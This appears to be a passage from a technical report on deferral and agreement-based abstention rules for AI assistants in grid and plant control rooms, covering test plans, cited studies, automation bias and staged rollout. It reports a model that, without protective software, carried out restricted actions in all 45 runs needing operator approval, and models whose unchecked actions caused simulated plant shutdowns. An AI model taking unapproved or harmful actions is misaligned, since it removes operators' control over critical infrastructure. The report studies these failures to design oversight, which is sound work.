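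**A stricter fallback after an alarm** depends on the alarm coming in time and on the remaining errors having lower scores than the right answers. On the exam questions, the small model exceeded the 10 percent target in 98 percent of simulated streams with an ordinary certified threshold, and in 44 percent with the complete system, including its fallback. For the larger model, the figure fell only from 100 to 84 percent. The two systems also used different scores, so the fallback may not account for the whole reduction. On the requests with a "none of the above" option, the small model's figure rose from 20 to 38 percent. The fallback withheld most of the answers, and the few that remained were no safer.

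A control room that already requires all ten samples to match can't raise its threshold, and drawing more samples wouldn't remove errors that the samples share. It then has to use a different check, such as a grid simulation, or defer every case until engineers understand the alarm.

### A test plan for a new site

Suppose a utility has tested a rule that answers only when all ten samples agree, and wants to use it in a different control room with a 5 percent error target. The checks below start with the problems that are easiest to find.

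1. **Repeat the old test on the new installation.** Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples and matching rule, then run the original benchmark again. The cases are the same, so a clear change in coverage or selective risk must come from the software or its settings. Resolve it before testing anything local.

2. **Compare the cases.** List the kinds of overload expected at the site and how common each one is. Count the benchmark cases of each kind. Defer any kind that the benchmark doesn't contain until local tests cover it, and reweight the rest for a first estimate of the risk.

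3. **Check the list of actions.** Ask operators which actions they used in past overloads and add any that are missing, along with "none of these". Then take 50 solved cases, delete the right action from each list and count how often all ten samples still agree on a switching action. A high count means that the rule gives little protection against an incomplete list.

4. **Run the assistant without showing its proposals.** Operators work as usual while the software records its samples. Engineers later decide the right action for each case, without seeing the assistant's answer and with data that the assistant didn't have, such as the final switching log. They should label every accepted case, and enough deferred ones to estimate accuracy and both unanimity rates, with separate results for emergencies.

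5. **Look for a large failure early.** After 50 accepted cases, stop if five or more are wrong. With the benchmark's risk of 2.7 percent, this would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. With the invented site's risk of 21 percent, it would happen about 99 percent of the time. At a risk of 9.7 percent, it would happen only about half the time, so passing this check isn't enough to release the rule.

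6. **Certify the rule on a number of cases fixed in advance.** To show with 95 percent confidence that selective risk is below 5 percent, the rule may make no errors in 59 accepted cases or at most two in 124. A rule with a true risk of 2.7 percent would pass the 124-case test only about a third of the time. With 500 accepted cases it may make 16 errors, and it would pass about four times in five. The 50 cases from the early check can count toward the total, because that check can only stop the trial and never approve the rule.

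7. **Release only the groups that passed.** Keep deferring the others, even if the overall figure meets the target. Save the frequencies of the proposed actions from the trial as the reference for later drift tests, and choose the accepted cases to audit after launch before the first proposal appears on an operator's screen.

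## Applying the rule to actions in critical infrastructure

Most of the evidence on agreement between samples comes from questions with one right answer. A control-room assistant instead proposes actions, and each action changes the system that the next decision depends on.

### Systems in use and systems in the laboratory

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions uses optimization to find a range of possible remedies and shows the evidence for and against each, and the operator chooses among them. The aim is to keep operators from relying too much or too little on a single recommendation that they can only accept or reject.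 An agreement rule, by contrast, shows the operator one action or none.

CoreSec has run for three years in the networks of Microsoft's Azure data centres, where it finds the component that caused a fault. It abstains when its monitoring data conflict. Neither its fault-finding nor its abstention is described as using a vote among samples from a language model.

The language-model systems below are still prototypes. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A digital twin is a software model of a real system, usually fed with measurements from it. The language model chooses among nine approved tools, such as a simulation of the grid at a given hour, and other software does the calculations. Operators have not tested the assistant yet, but a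 study with them is planned.

Mylonas and colleagues also compare earlier grid assistants. eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, checks a model's output against a digital twin and includes a procedure for human validation. GridMind connects language-model agents to conventional solvers and ran on standard test grids. Mylonas and colleagues found no published description of either system having a mechanism that blocks an unapproved action.

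In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language models as operators of a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. The software can change setpoints, start spare pumps and reduce production, but it can't override the plant's protective shutdowns. The paper compares several ways of checking a proposed action but doesn't test agreement among repeated samples.

### Why agreement on actions is harder to read

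Suppose that closing breaker 14, opening breaker 9 and lowering the output of plant B would each relieve an overloaded line. All numbers in this subsection are invented. Ten samples split four, three and three among these actions. Every sample is right, but the most common action has a vote share of only 0.4, so the eight-of-ten rule defers the case. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would allow an answer here, but it would also allow a wrong action that four samples propose, even when the other six are right.

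One remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each action on the list. All three could then get ten votes out of ten, but the software would have to draw ten samples for every action. Another is to simulate each proposal and group those with the same effect, such as bringing every line below its rating. Either way, the answer key has to include every acceptable action. If it records only what the operator did, other good proposals count as errors and the measured selective risk is too high.

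Numerical settings cause a different problem, because two values can be close when only one of them is safe. Suppose plant B must cut its output by at least 40 megawatts, and five samples give a cut of 38 while the other five give 42. With a tolerance of 5 megawatts, all ten match, but the cut of 38 would leave the line overloaded. Two settings should therefore count as matching only if they fall on the same side of every limit that matters. Averaging the samples doesn't solve the problem, because the average can be an action that none of them contained. For example, if half the samples raise a flow by 30 megawatts and half lower it by 30, the average is no change.

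Samples rarely agree on every step of a plan with several steps. If each sample has a 95 percent chance of choosing the most common action at each of five steps, it has a 77 percent chance of producing the most common plan ($0.95^5$). Ten independent samples would all produce that plan 8 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a one-step plan.

The software could instead take a vote at each step, using fresh measurements. But if the samples agree on two steps and split on the third, the operator has to take over the grid partway through a switching sequence. Voting at each step is therefore suitable only when the grid can safely remain in every intermediate state. Otherwise, the samples should agree on the whole plan before anyone starts it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that warns operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low, which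 would give them more time to take over.

Actions that each look reasonable can together shut down a plant. In one OperAItor scenario, the plant's hydrogen vent lost capacity. With no check on its actions, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano repeatedly reduced production and changed the pressure setting. The original fault went away, but the plant still shut down after about 237 minutes, when a drum in another part of the process had run too low.

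### A consistency threshold for security actions

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) sets a threshold on the consistency of proposed actions. The paper's software plans how to restore a computer network after a cyberattack, using actions such as disconnecting an infected server or restoring data from a backup. It chooses each action in five steps.

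1. The language model reads the security logs and the list of earlier actions, then proposes $N$ candidates. The tests used three.
2. For each candidate $i$, the same model predicts $T_i$, the time remaining until recovery after that action.
3. The software calculates a consistency score from the spread of the predictions,

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar T)^2\right),$$

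where $\bar T$ is their average and $\beta$ controls how quickly the score falls as they diverge. In the tests, $\beta$ was 0.9.

4. If $\lambda$ is above the threshold, the software selects the candidate with the shortest predicted time.
5. If not, it abstains and gets feedback on the action it would have selected, for example by trying it in a digital twin or asking an expert. It adds the feedback to the prompt and returns to the first step.

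The score compares predicted outcomes, so three different actions can count as consistent if the model predicts that they will work equally well. Samples that propose different but acceptable actions are therefore not marked as inconsistent just because the actions differ. However, three useless actions also get a perfect score of 1 if the model makes the same wrong prediction for each.

In the paper's example, the candidate actions are isolating a database server, blocking an internet address and updating the firewall rules, with predicted times of 10, 12 and 11. Hammar and colleagues describe these estimates as similar, but they score only 0.55, below the 0.9 threshold used in the experiments. Even predictions of 10, 10 and 11 would score just 0.82, so whole-number predictions meet the threshold only if all three are identical.

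The score also depends on the unit of time. Converting hours to minutes multiplies the squared differences by 3,600, so predictions that scored as nearly consistent in hours would score close to 0 in minutes. An engineer who uses the formula with a different unit has to choose $\beta$ again.

#### What the proofs cover

The paper calls an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time to recovery, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected $n$ cases in which the software would have selected a hallucinated action. They ranked the consistency scores from lowest to highest and took the score at position

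$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa)\rceil,$$

where $\kappa$ is the permitted chance that a hallucinated case passes and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and a $\kappa$ of 5 percent, this is the 96th score. A new hallucinated case from the same source then passes with probability at most 5 percent.

The proved limit applies to the share of bad cases that pass, which differs from the share of released actions that are bad. Suppose the proposal is bad in 20 percent of cases, and 5 percent of the bad cases and half of the good ones pass. Bad actions then make up 2.4 percent of those released. On a difficult night, the proposal might be bad in 60 percent of cases, and only a tenth of the good ones might pass. If 5 percent of the bad cases still passed, the limit would hold, but bad actions would make up 43 percent of those released.

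The limit also applies to only one check, but the software tries again after each abstention, and each new set of candidates gives a bad action another chance to pass. Feedback should improve the later sets, but it also changes the prompt, so they no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. The proof requires that they do.

A second proof concerns learning from feedback. It limits the *regret*, the total expected shortfall compared with choosing the best action every time. After $K$ rounds with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the regret is at most

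$$C\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,K\ln K},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This grows more slowly than $K$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

The proof assumes that the model selects each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so far. It also assumes that the feedback is an unbiased numerical measurement, whereas the experiment used written explanations. The further claim that the candidates eventually become consistent requires a single best action, which doesn't exist when an overloaded line has three equally good remedies.

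#### What the incident-response test found

Hammar and colleagues tested their method offline on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. They ran it on a 14-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned, and compared it with three much larger general models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Their system needed 12.0 actions on average to recover from an incident, while the best of the others needed 16.2. The paper calls this number of actions "recovery time", but it does not measure time in minutes.

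Fine-tuning and feedback could explain much of that difference. Switching off only abstention is a better test of the threshold, and it raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2 to 6 percent.

That protection came with many unnecessary requests for feedback. The software made 2.24 requests on average, of which 1.13 were unnecessary. These matter little if a simulator can answer them, but if a control-room operator has to answer, about half of the interruptions would be needless.

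### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes the problem that led its authors to develop CoreSec. Their earlier software gave each component in a data centre a weighted score based on several monitoring sources and reported the highest-scoring one as the cause. Some component is always slightly faulty in a data centre with thousands of switches, so the software reported a cause even when the network wasn't at fault. Its false-positive rate was between 18 and 22 percent. A majority vote among ten samples also always produces a winner, unless it has to meet a threshold.

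CoreSec gives each monitoring source one of four roles.

| Role | Effect | Example for a cable between a server and its switch |
|---|---|---|
| Requisite | If the data are missing or out of date, CoreSec abstains | The server's report on whether the link has a signal |
| Required | All such sources must support the verdict | Counts of transmission errors |
| Sufficient | One such source can decide the verdict alone | Reports that applications can't reach the network |
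| Optional | It adds support but can't decide | Recent software events on the switch |

Gaikwad and Pandey report that CoreSec has processed more than 700,000 incidents and that false positives are now below 1 percent. Abstentions fell from an initial 10 percent to 1.5 percent in the most recent six months. These are the developers' own figures. If the 1 percent refers to all incidents, it would still allow up to about 7,000 false positives.

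The results don't show that agreement among samples would work as well. CoreSec observes the network in different ways, through test traffic, error counters and reports from servers, so a fault in one source may leave the others intact. Ten samples from a language model all come from the same prompt, so a fault in the prompt may affect them all. CoreSec also identifies the cause of an incident after it happens, which is easier to check than the choice of an action for a grid that is still changing.

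A check for required data would be useful in a power-grid control room. The software could require recent readings of breaker positions and line loadings, and defer the case if either is missing, however the AI samples vote. This would catch a sensor feed that has stopped sending readings, but not a wrong reading with a current timestamp.

Engineers who copy the published procedure should correct an ambiguity in what it means for a source to pass. The paper defines a source as passing when its reading looks healthy, but its pseudocode marks a component as faulty when a sufficient source passes. If the pseudocode is implemented literally, a healthy reading could trigger a fault verdict.

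### Errors that arrive together

Suppose the control-room assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. If 50 of those errors fall among 200 recommendations made during storms, the error rate in storms is 25 percent. In the rest of the year it is about 0.5 percent. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this subsection.)

A random audit could miss the problem. Among 300 recommendations chosen from the whole year, about six would come from storms, and the audit would have a 22 percent chance of including none of the 50 storm errors. Auditors should check storm recommendations separately, and if there are only 200 a year, they can check them all.

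Even 200 cases may contain little information about the next storm. Errors within one storm often share a cause, such as a damaged sensor. If $n$ cases come from storms with $m$ cases each, and the correlation between errors in the same storm is $\rho$, they carry about as much information about the error rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. For four storms with 50 recommendations each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about eight. The 25 percent rate is therefore very uncertain, and next year's storms could be much better or much worse.

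The same correlation makes the first error in a storm a useful warning. If $p$ is the usual error rate in storms, the chance that another recommendation in the same storm is wrong, given that one has been wrong, is

$$p+\rho(1-p)=0.25+0.5\times0.75,$$

or about 63 percent. A control room should stop showing the assistant's proposals after the first confirmed error in a storm, until engineers know the cause.

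Errors that occur close together can also do more damage than the same number spread over a year. Grid operators generally try to keep the system able to withstand the loss of any one component, a standard known as N-1. Two wrong switching actions within an hour, with a line already down, could exceed what the grid can withstand. The break-even calculation for a threshold underestimates this danger because it uses a fixed loss per error. For storms, a utility should also estimate the chance of several wrong actions occurring together.

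### What physical checks can establish

A power-flow simulation calculates the voltages and line loadings that would follow from a proposed action. It needs the loads, the generators' output and the positions of the breakers. Numerical solvers have done this calculation for decades, and there is evidence that language models do it badly on their own.

Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, tested six open models on optimal power flow, the standard problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost while keeping the grid within its limits. The models, which had 8 or 32 billion parameters, had to write down the solution without a solver. The test grids had 14, 30 or 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect.

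Bernier and colleagues checked whether each generator's output and each bus voltage was within its permitted range. They also checked that the power at each bus balanced,

$$\sqrt{\Delta P^2+\Delta Q^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the mismatches in active and reactive power, the two components of power in an alternating-current grid, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Each mismatch is the difference between the power the proposed generation would supply and the power implied by the proposed voltages.

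The models satisfied about 55 to 60 percent of the constraints, with little difference between small and medium models. On the 14-bus grid, one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters met all the generator limits and 98.7 percent of the voltage limits, but balanced the power at only 7.5 percent of buses. Because the balance conditions made up about 40 percent of the constraints, a model could score about 60 percent by keeping every number within its range and ignoring how power flows through the network.

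Training on solved examples improved the format of the answers but not their physical feasibility. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for satisfying the constraints helped modestly on some grids. Larger models, or models with access to a solver, might do much better. The study didn't measure agreement either, but it shows why a vote among samples can't replace the calculation. If a model has learned to produce numbers that only look plausible, repeated samples could agree on an impossible state of the grid.

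| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | The model would probably make the same proposal again | Whether the proposal is right |
| Hard operating limits | The command is within its permitted range | Whether a permitted command helps in this situation |
| Power-flow simulation | Line loadings and voltages would stay within limits if the data and model are correct | Whether they are correct, and anything outside the model, such as a crew working on the line |
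| A separate reading of the equipment | The breaker is in the position that the model assumes | Whether moving it is a good idea |

In OperAItor's chemical plant, a permitted command made one of the faults worse. The reflux drum, which collects condensed liquid at the top of a distillation column and returns part of it to the column, was leaking. Without a check on its actions, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setting. The new setting was within the allowed range, but it drained the drum faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

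In additional trials on six scenarios where the system had failed, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini often proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining, even when the prompt included the relevant information about the drum. These trials did not use voting, but an agreement rule could let through a mistake that recurs like this.

#### How well the checks worked in the simulated plant

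Vyas and Mercangöz compared five configurations. The first executed any command that was valid in form and within the permitted range. In the second, the language model reviewed its own proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth used fixed rules to check whether the proposal cited trusted measurements, named the relevant hazard and followed the required procedure. The fifth added a simulation to those rules. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant shutdown. The next table shows the number of shutdowns for each configuration.

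| Model | No further check | Review by the same model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The checks made the most difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes and when the model was very small. Having models review their own proposals did little for most of them and seemed to make two configurations worse. Each result comes from a single run of the 20 scenarios, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance. The configurations also differed in how the model planned and what feedback it received. For Llama 3.2 3B, having to fill in a structured record may have helped as much as the rules.

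The conditions favoured simulation. The simulator was an exact copy of the plant and had access to its true state, while a real digital twin would have errors in both its model and its data on the plant's state. The plant was also paused while the software worked. For GPT-5 nano, a decision with simulation took two to three minutes on average. That might be too slow for an overloaded power line, although a power-flow calculation for one switching action should be much faster than simulating half an hour of a chemical plant.

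Even an exact simulator can only evaluate the actions it is given. In four scenarios, the plant's condenser lost cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within safe limits, so even a unanimous vote for one would have been wrong. This is another reason to include "none of these" in the assistant's list and to defer the case when that is the samples' answer.

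#### Combining simulation with a vote

The digital twin built by Mylonas and colleagues has data on total electricity demand but not on demand at each point in the grid, so it divides the total equally among 20 loads. It also divides each type of generation equally among the generators of that type. These approximations are good enough for testing whether a language model calls the right tool, but an operator couldn't rely on them to predict whether a particular line will overload, because that depends on where the demand is.

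Their software does handle missing data sensibly. It never replaces a missing measurement with a zero. If the solver fails to find a solution, the software reports that the assessment is unavailable instead of reporting "no violations", which would make a failed check look like an approval.

When engineers add a simulation to an agreement rule, the software should still count the samples whose proposed actions fail the simulation. Suppose six of ten samples propose actions that fail, and the other four propose closing breaker 14, which passes. If the software counted only those four, agreement would appear perfect, but the vote share across all ten is 0.4, so the software should defer the case. The fact that most of the proposals were unsafe is a reason to doubt the model's assessment of the situation.

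Suppose a simulation of the thousand invented overloads rejects the four unanimous errors that came from a misconception and no right answers. If it uses the same stale data as the model, it still passes the six errors that came from those data. That leaves six errors among 496 answers, a selective risk of 1.2 percent.

### Approval gates and the EU AI Act

The software around Mylonas and colleagues' language model enforces four rules that the model can't override. Only approved tools may run, and each request has a maximum number of steps. Certain actions need an operator's approval. Every number in the results section of an answer must come from the grid software or from the validated request.

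All four rules held in the main test of 590 runs, which included attempts to manipulate the model. They also held in another 1,416 runs with four different models. Without the protective software, the same model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that should have required approval. Enforcing the rules added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

These tests show that the model can't bypass the approval step, but not that approval catches mistakes, because a test program acting as the operator approved the proposals automatically. In three of 60 ordinary approval tasks, the model proposed simulating the loss of one power line when the request had named two. The approval step worked as designed each time, but a person would have had to notice the missing line. The restricted tools only ran simulations and forecasts, so the tests didn't involve switching real equipment.

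The model chose the wrong tool or arguments in 11 of 310 ordinary requests. In one case, it answered a question about electricity demand with a forecast of generation. Checking where a number came from can't catch this kind of error, because the number was genuine and correctly labeled.

Mylonas and colleagues base the approval requirement partly on the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A utility planning to use the assistant needs legal advice on whether the assistant counts as a safety component and which date applies.

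The prototype also records every tool call, blocked request and approval, a requirement the researchers draw from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. For an agreement rule, the equivalent record would include all ten samples, the agreement score, the threshold and the time of each measurement in the prompt. Without the measurement times, investigators would struggle to tell whether ten matching proposals came from a misconception or from a sensor that had stopped an hour earlier.

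## Handing cases to operators and rechecking the threshold in service

In the approval tests of the Greek grid assistant, a program played the operator and accepted every proposal. A real operator who has seen fifty good proposals in a row may accept almost everything too. The same operator also receives the cases on which the samples disagreed, often several at once, and a certified selective risk doesn't account for either problem.

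### Accepting agreed advice without checking it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the software doesn't flag. In a control room, an operator could overlook a line that is about to disconnect if all ten samples choose "no action".

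*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians got the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the diagnostic reasoning.

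The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so the 14-point gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of flawed advice. It doesn't show how much worse the physicians given flawed advice did than they would have done with no advice. The average also seems to cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

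A run of good advice may make the problem worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. With a selective risk of 2 percent, a grid operator would see 49 correct proposals for every wrong one, a much longer run of good advice than the radiologists had.

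Other experiments found less harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted an X-ray image before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Answering first may protect people from the AI's errors, although differences between the tasks could also explain the smaller effect.

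The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. Grid operators are experts with a strong reason to check. They may therefore do better than Qazi's physicians, whose patients were fictitious, but a utility shouldn't assume so without a test.

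### Testing operators in a simulator

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe how to test the way power grid operators use software recommendations. Their software recommends actions to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. They measure how long the operator takes, how much the operator changes the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. They also ask about trust after each trial and record the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises. Because they score the state of the grid, they don't need a single right answer when several actions would work. But they report on only one pilot participant, so the study can't show how often operators accept bad advice.

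Larger experiments have used simulated chemical plants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put four groups of 23 people in a simulated formaldehyde control room and gave one group AI decision support. Its participants were mostly students and junior engineers, with an average age of 25, so the results are weak evidence of how experienced operators would behave. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar simulator to compare people with and without an AI suggestion box.

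*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the kinds of bad advice that an air traffic controller would have to catch. A recommended route can resolve one conflict and create another, or the software can lack information that the controller has. Both problems have close equivalents on a grid.

A utility can mix proposals like these with many good ones in its training simulator and count how many of the wrong ones operators accept. It should also count the good ones they reject, since an operator who distrusts everything gets no benefit from the assistant. If operators accept 60 percent of wrong proposals (an invented figure), a selective risk of 2 percent leads to wrong actions in 1.2 percent of answered cases. Until a utility has measured this, it should assume that operators accept every wrong proposal, which is also the assumption in the cost formula for the threshold.

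### How overload undermines the threshold

Suppose the assistant handles 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and answers 60 percent of them. (All numbers in this subsection are invented.) The other 200 go to one operator, who has 2.4 minutes for each if they take no breaks and have no other duties.

Even if reviews average only two minutes, cases will queue because they arrive at uneven intervals. The next table gives the average wait before a review starts if cases arrive at random times. The lower figure assumes that every review takes exactly two minutes, and the higher figure assumes that review times vary widely (an exponential distribution).

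| Coverage | Cases to review | Time available per case | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 150 | 3.2 minutes | 1.7 to 3.3 minutes |
| 60% | 200 | 2.4 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |
| 50% | 250 | 1.9 minutes | Grows throughout the shift |

Reducing coverage from 70 to 60 percent gives operators a third more cases to review but triples the average wait. An overloaded power line may not last ten minutes. Waits are longer during storms because the cases arrive together. If ten arrive at once, the last one waits 18 minutes.

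Operators who fall behind will probably check less carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". The next table assumes that the operator's error rate rises from 1 percent at 100 reviews per shift to 3 percent at 200 and 10 percent at 300.

| Coverage | Wrong answers released | Operator errors | Total errors | Expected total if operators always err 1% of the time |
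|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 12 of 400 | 1 of 100 | 13 | 13 |
| 60% | 3 of 300 | 6 of 200 | 9 | 5 |
| 40% | 1 of 200 | 30 of 300 | 31 | 4 |

An engineer who measured the operator's error rate on a quiet day would choose 40 percent coverage and expect four errors per shift. The control room would have 31 errors, more than twice as many as under the most lenient rule, even though selective risk, the figure on the certificate, would be at its lowest.

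The deferred cases are also harder than average, at least for the assistant. Its most common answer was wrong in 15 percent of the thousand invented overloads, but in 28 percent of those that the ten-of-ten rule deferred. If operators find the same cases difficult, their error rate on ordinary overloads understates how often they will be wrong on deferred ones.

The break-even formula lets more answers through as operators make more mistakes, so a control room that applies it automatically will accept the most answers without review when operators are too busy to catch the model's mistakes. It is better to add a second operator or drop recommendations that aren't worth reviewing. If neither is possible, engineers should set a threshold for each staffing level in advance and test each one with cases arriving at a realistic pace.

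### What a deferred case should carry

An operator who receives only an alarm has to start from nothing. In an invented example, a more useful deferral would list "close breaker 14" with six votes, "open breaker 9" with three and "lower plant B" with one. It would also give the line loading that would follow from each action, the six minutes left before the line disconnects, and the age of the reading for breaker 14, which is 52 minutes. The old reading might explain the split vote, which the operator could resolve with a phone call.

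The right amount of detail to give an operator depends on the time left. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud as they worked at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain but operators have time to compare plans. Closer to the event, the problem is clearer but they have less time. The paper proposes that in an emergency the operator set limits, such as a region and a maximum of five minutes, and the software quickly search for a plan within them. For problems expected later in the day, the operator and the software would prepare several plans together. These proposals still need tests with operators.

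The file should also include evidence against the leading answer. The software could add any document that changed some of the samples' answers. The counter-evidence search by Wang and colleagues changed wrong answers more often than right ones.

#### Whether to show the agreement score

The closest evidence comes from a follow-up trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group of physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

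The trial tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. More importantly, the case rating was an average from three models of different families, whereas an agreement score comes from the same model as the answer and would be high for an error that the model makes every time. Under a ten-of-ten rule, every accepted proposal has a perfect score, so displaying it can't help the operator decide which proposals to doubt and could even discourage checking.

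Confidence can also rise without good reason. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians got 62.5 percent of diagnoses right when a decision aid suggested the right one and 40.0 percent when it didn't. They felt somewhat more confident when they used the aid, but their confidence didn't depend on whether its suggestion was right.

For accepted cases, a track record is probably more useful to operators than a score. An example is "10 of the last 500 unanimous proposals were wrong, all of them after a breaker had moved". For deferred cases, the vote counts at least show the model's uncertainty. Both displays need to be tested in the simulator to see whether they improve operators' decisions.

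### Learning to defer

An agreement rule considers only how consistent the model is. *Learning to defer* trains the rule on cases where both the model's answer and the person's are on record, so that each case goes to whichever is likely to do better. As before, let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers case $x$ and 0 if it defers. Training looks for the $g$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[g(x_i)\,\ell_i^{M}+\big(1-g(x_i)\big)\big(\ell_i^{H}+c\big)\Big],$$

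where $\ell_i^M$ is 1 if the model was wrong on case $i$, $\ell_i^H$ is 1 if the person was wrong, and $c$ is the cost of a deferral as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose eight of ten samples agree in each of 200 cases (all the numbers here are invented). In 100 of the cases, a crew is working at a substation, and the model makes 25 errors where operators would make 1. In the other 100, several lines affect one another, and the model makes 5 errors where operators would make 12. An agreement threshold treats all 200 cases alike, so there are 30 errors if the system answers them and 13 if it defers them. A learned rule that defers only the cases with a crew on site reduces the total to 6. The software needs access to the work orders to identify those cases, because the vote split is the same in both groups.

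The deferral rule has to be trained on decisions that operators made without seeing the model's proposal. Otherwise, it learns how they behave under the model's influence. It also learns how well they perform at the workload they had at the time. If it was trained on calm weeks, it may send one person too many cases during a storm because that person handled similar cases well in those weeks. Engineers should train the rule with realistic queues, limit how many cases it can defer per hour, and specify what happens to the rest. They then have to freeze it and certify it on new cases, as they would any other rule.

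### From silent trial to withdrawal

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help run computer networks. It finds fairly strong evidence for systems that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less for systems that change configurations or act on their own. It proposes tying each level of authority to the tools allowed, the evidence required, checks that nobody can bypass, and duties to undo and record changes.

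Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting a good record in one class toward authority in another. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want grid tools to be introduced gradually, so that operators can learn when to trust them. The control-room assistant could be introduced in the following stages.

| Stage | What operators see | What allows the next stage |
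|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nothing, while the software records its samples | A certified selective risk for each kind of overload, and the operators' own error rate on the same cases |
| Limited launch | Proposals for one reversible action, on well-staffed shifts | Audited errors within the target, short queues, and few planted errors accepted in the simulator |
| Wider use | One more kind of action at a time | Separate evidence for each |
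| Withdrawal | Nothing, as in the silent trial | A known cause and a new silent trial |

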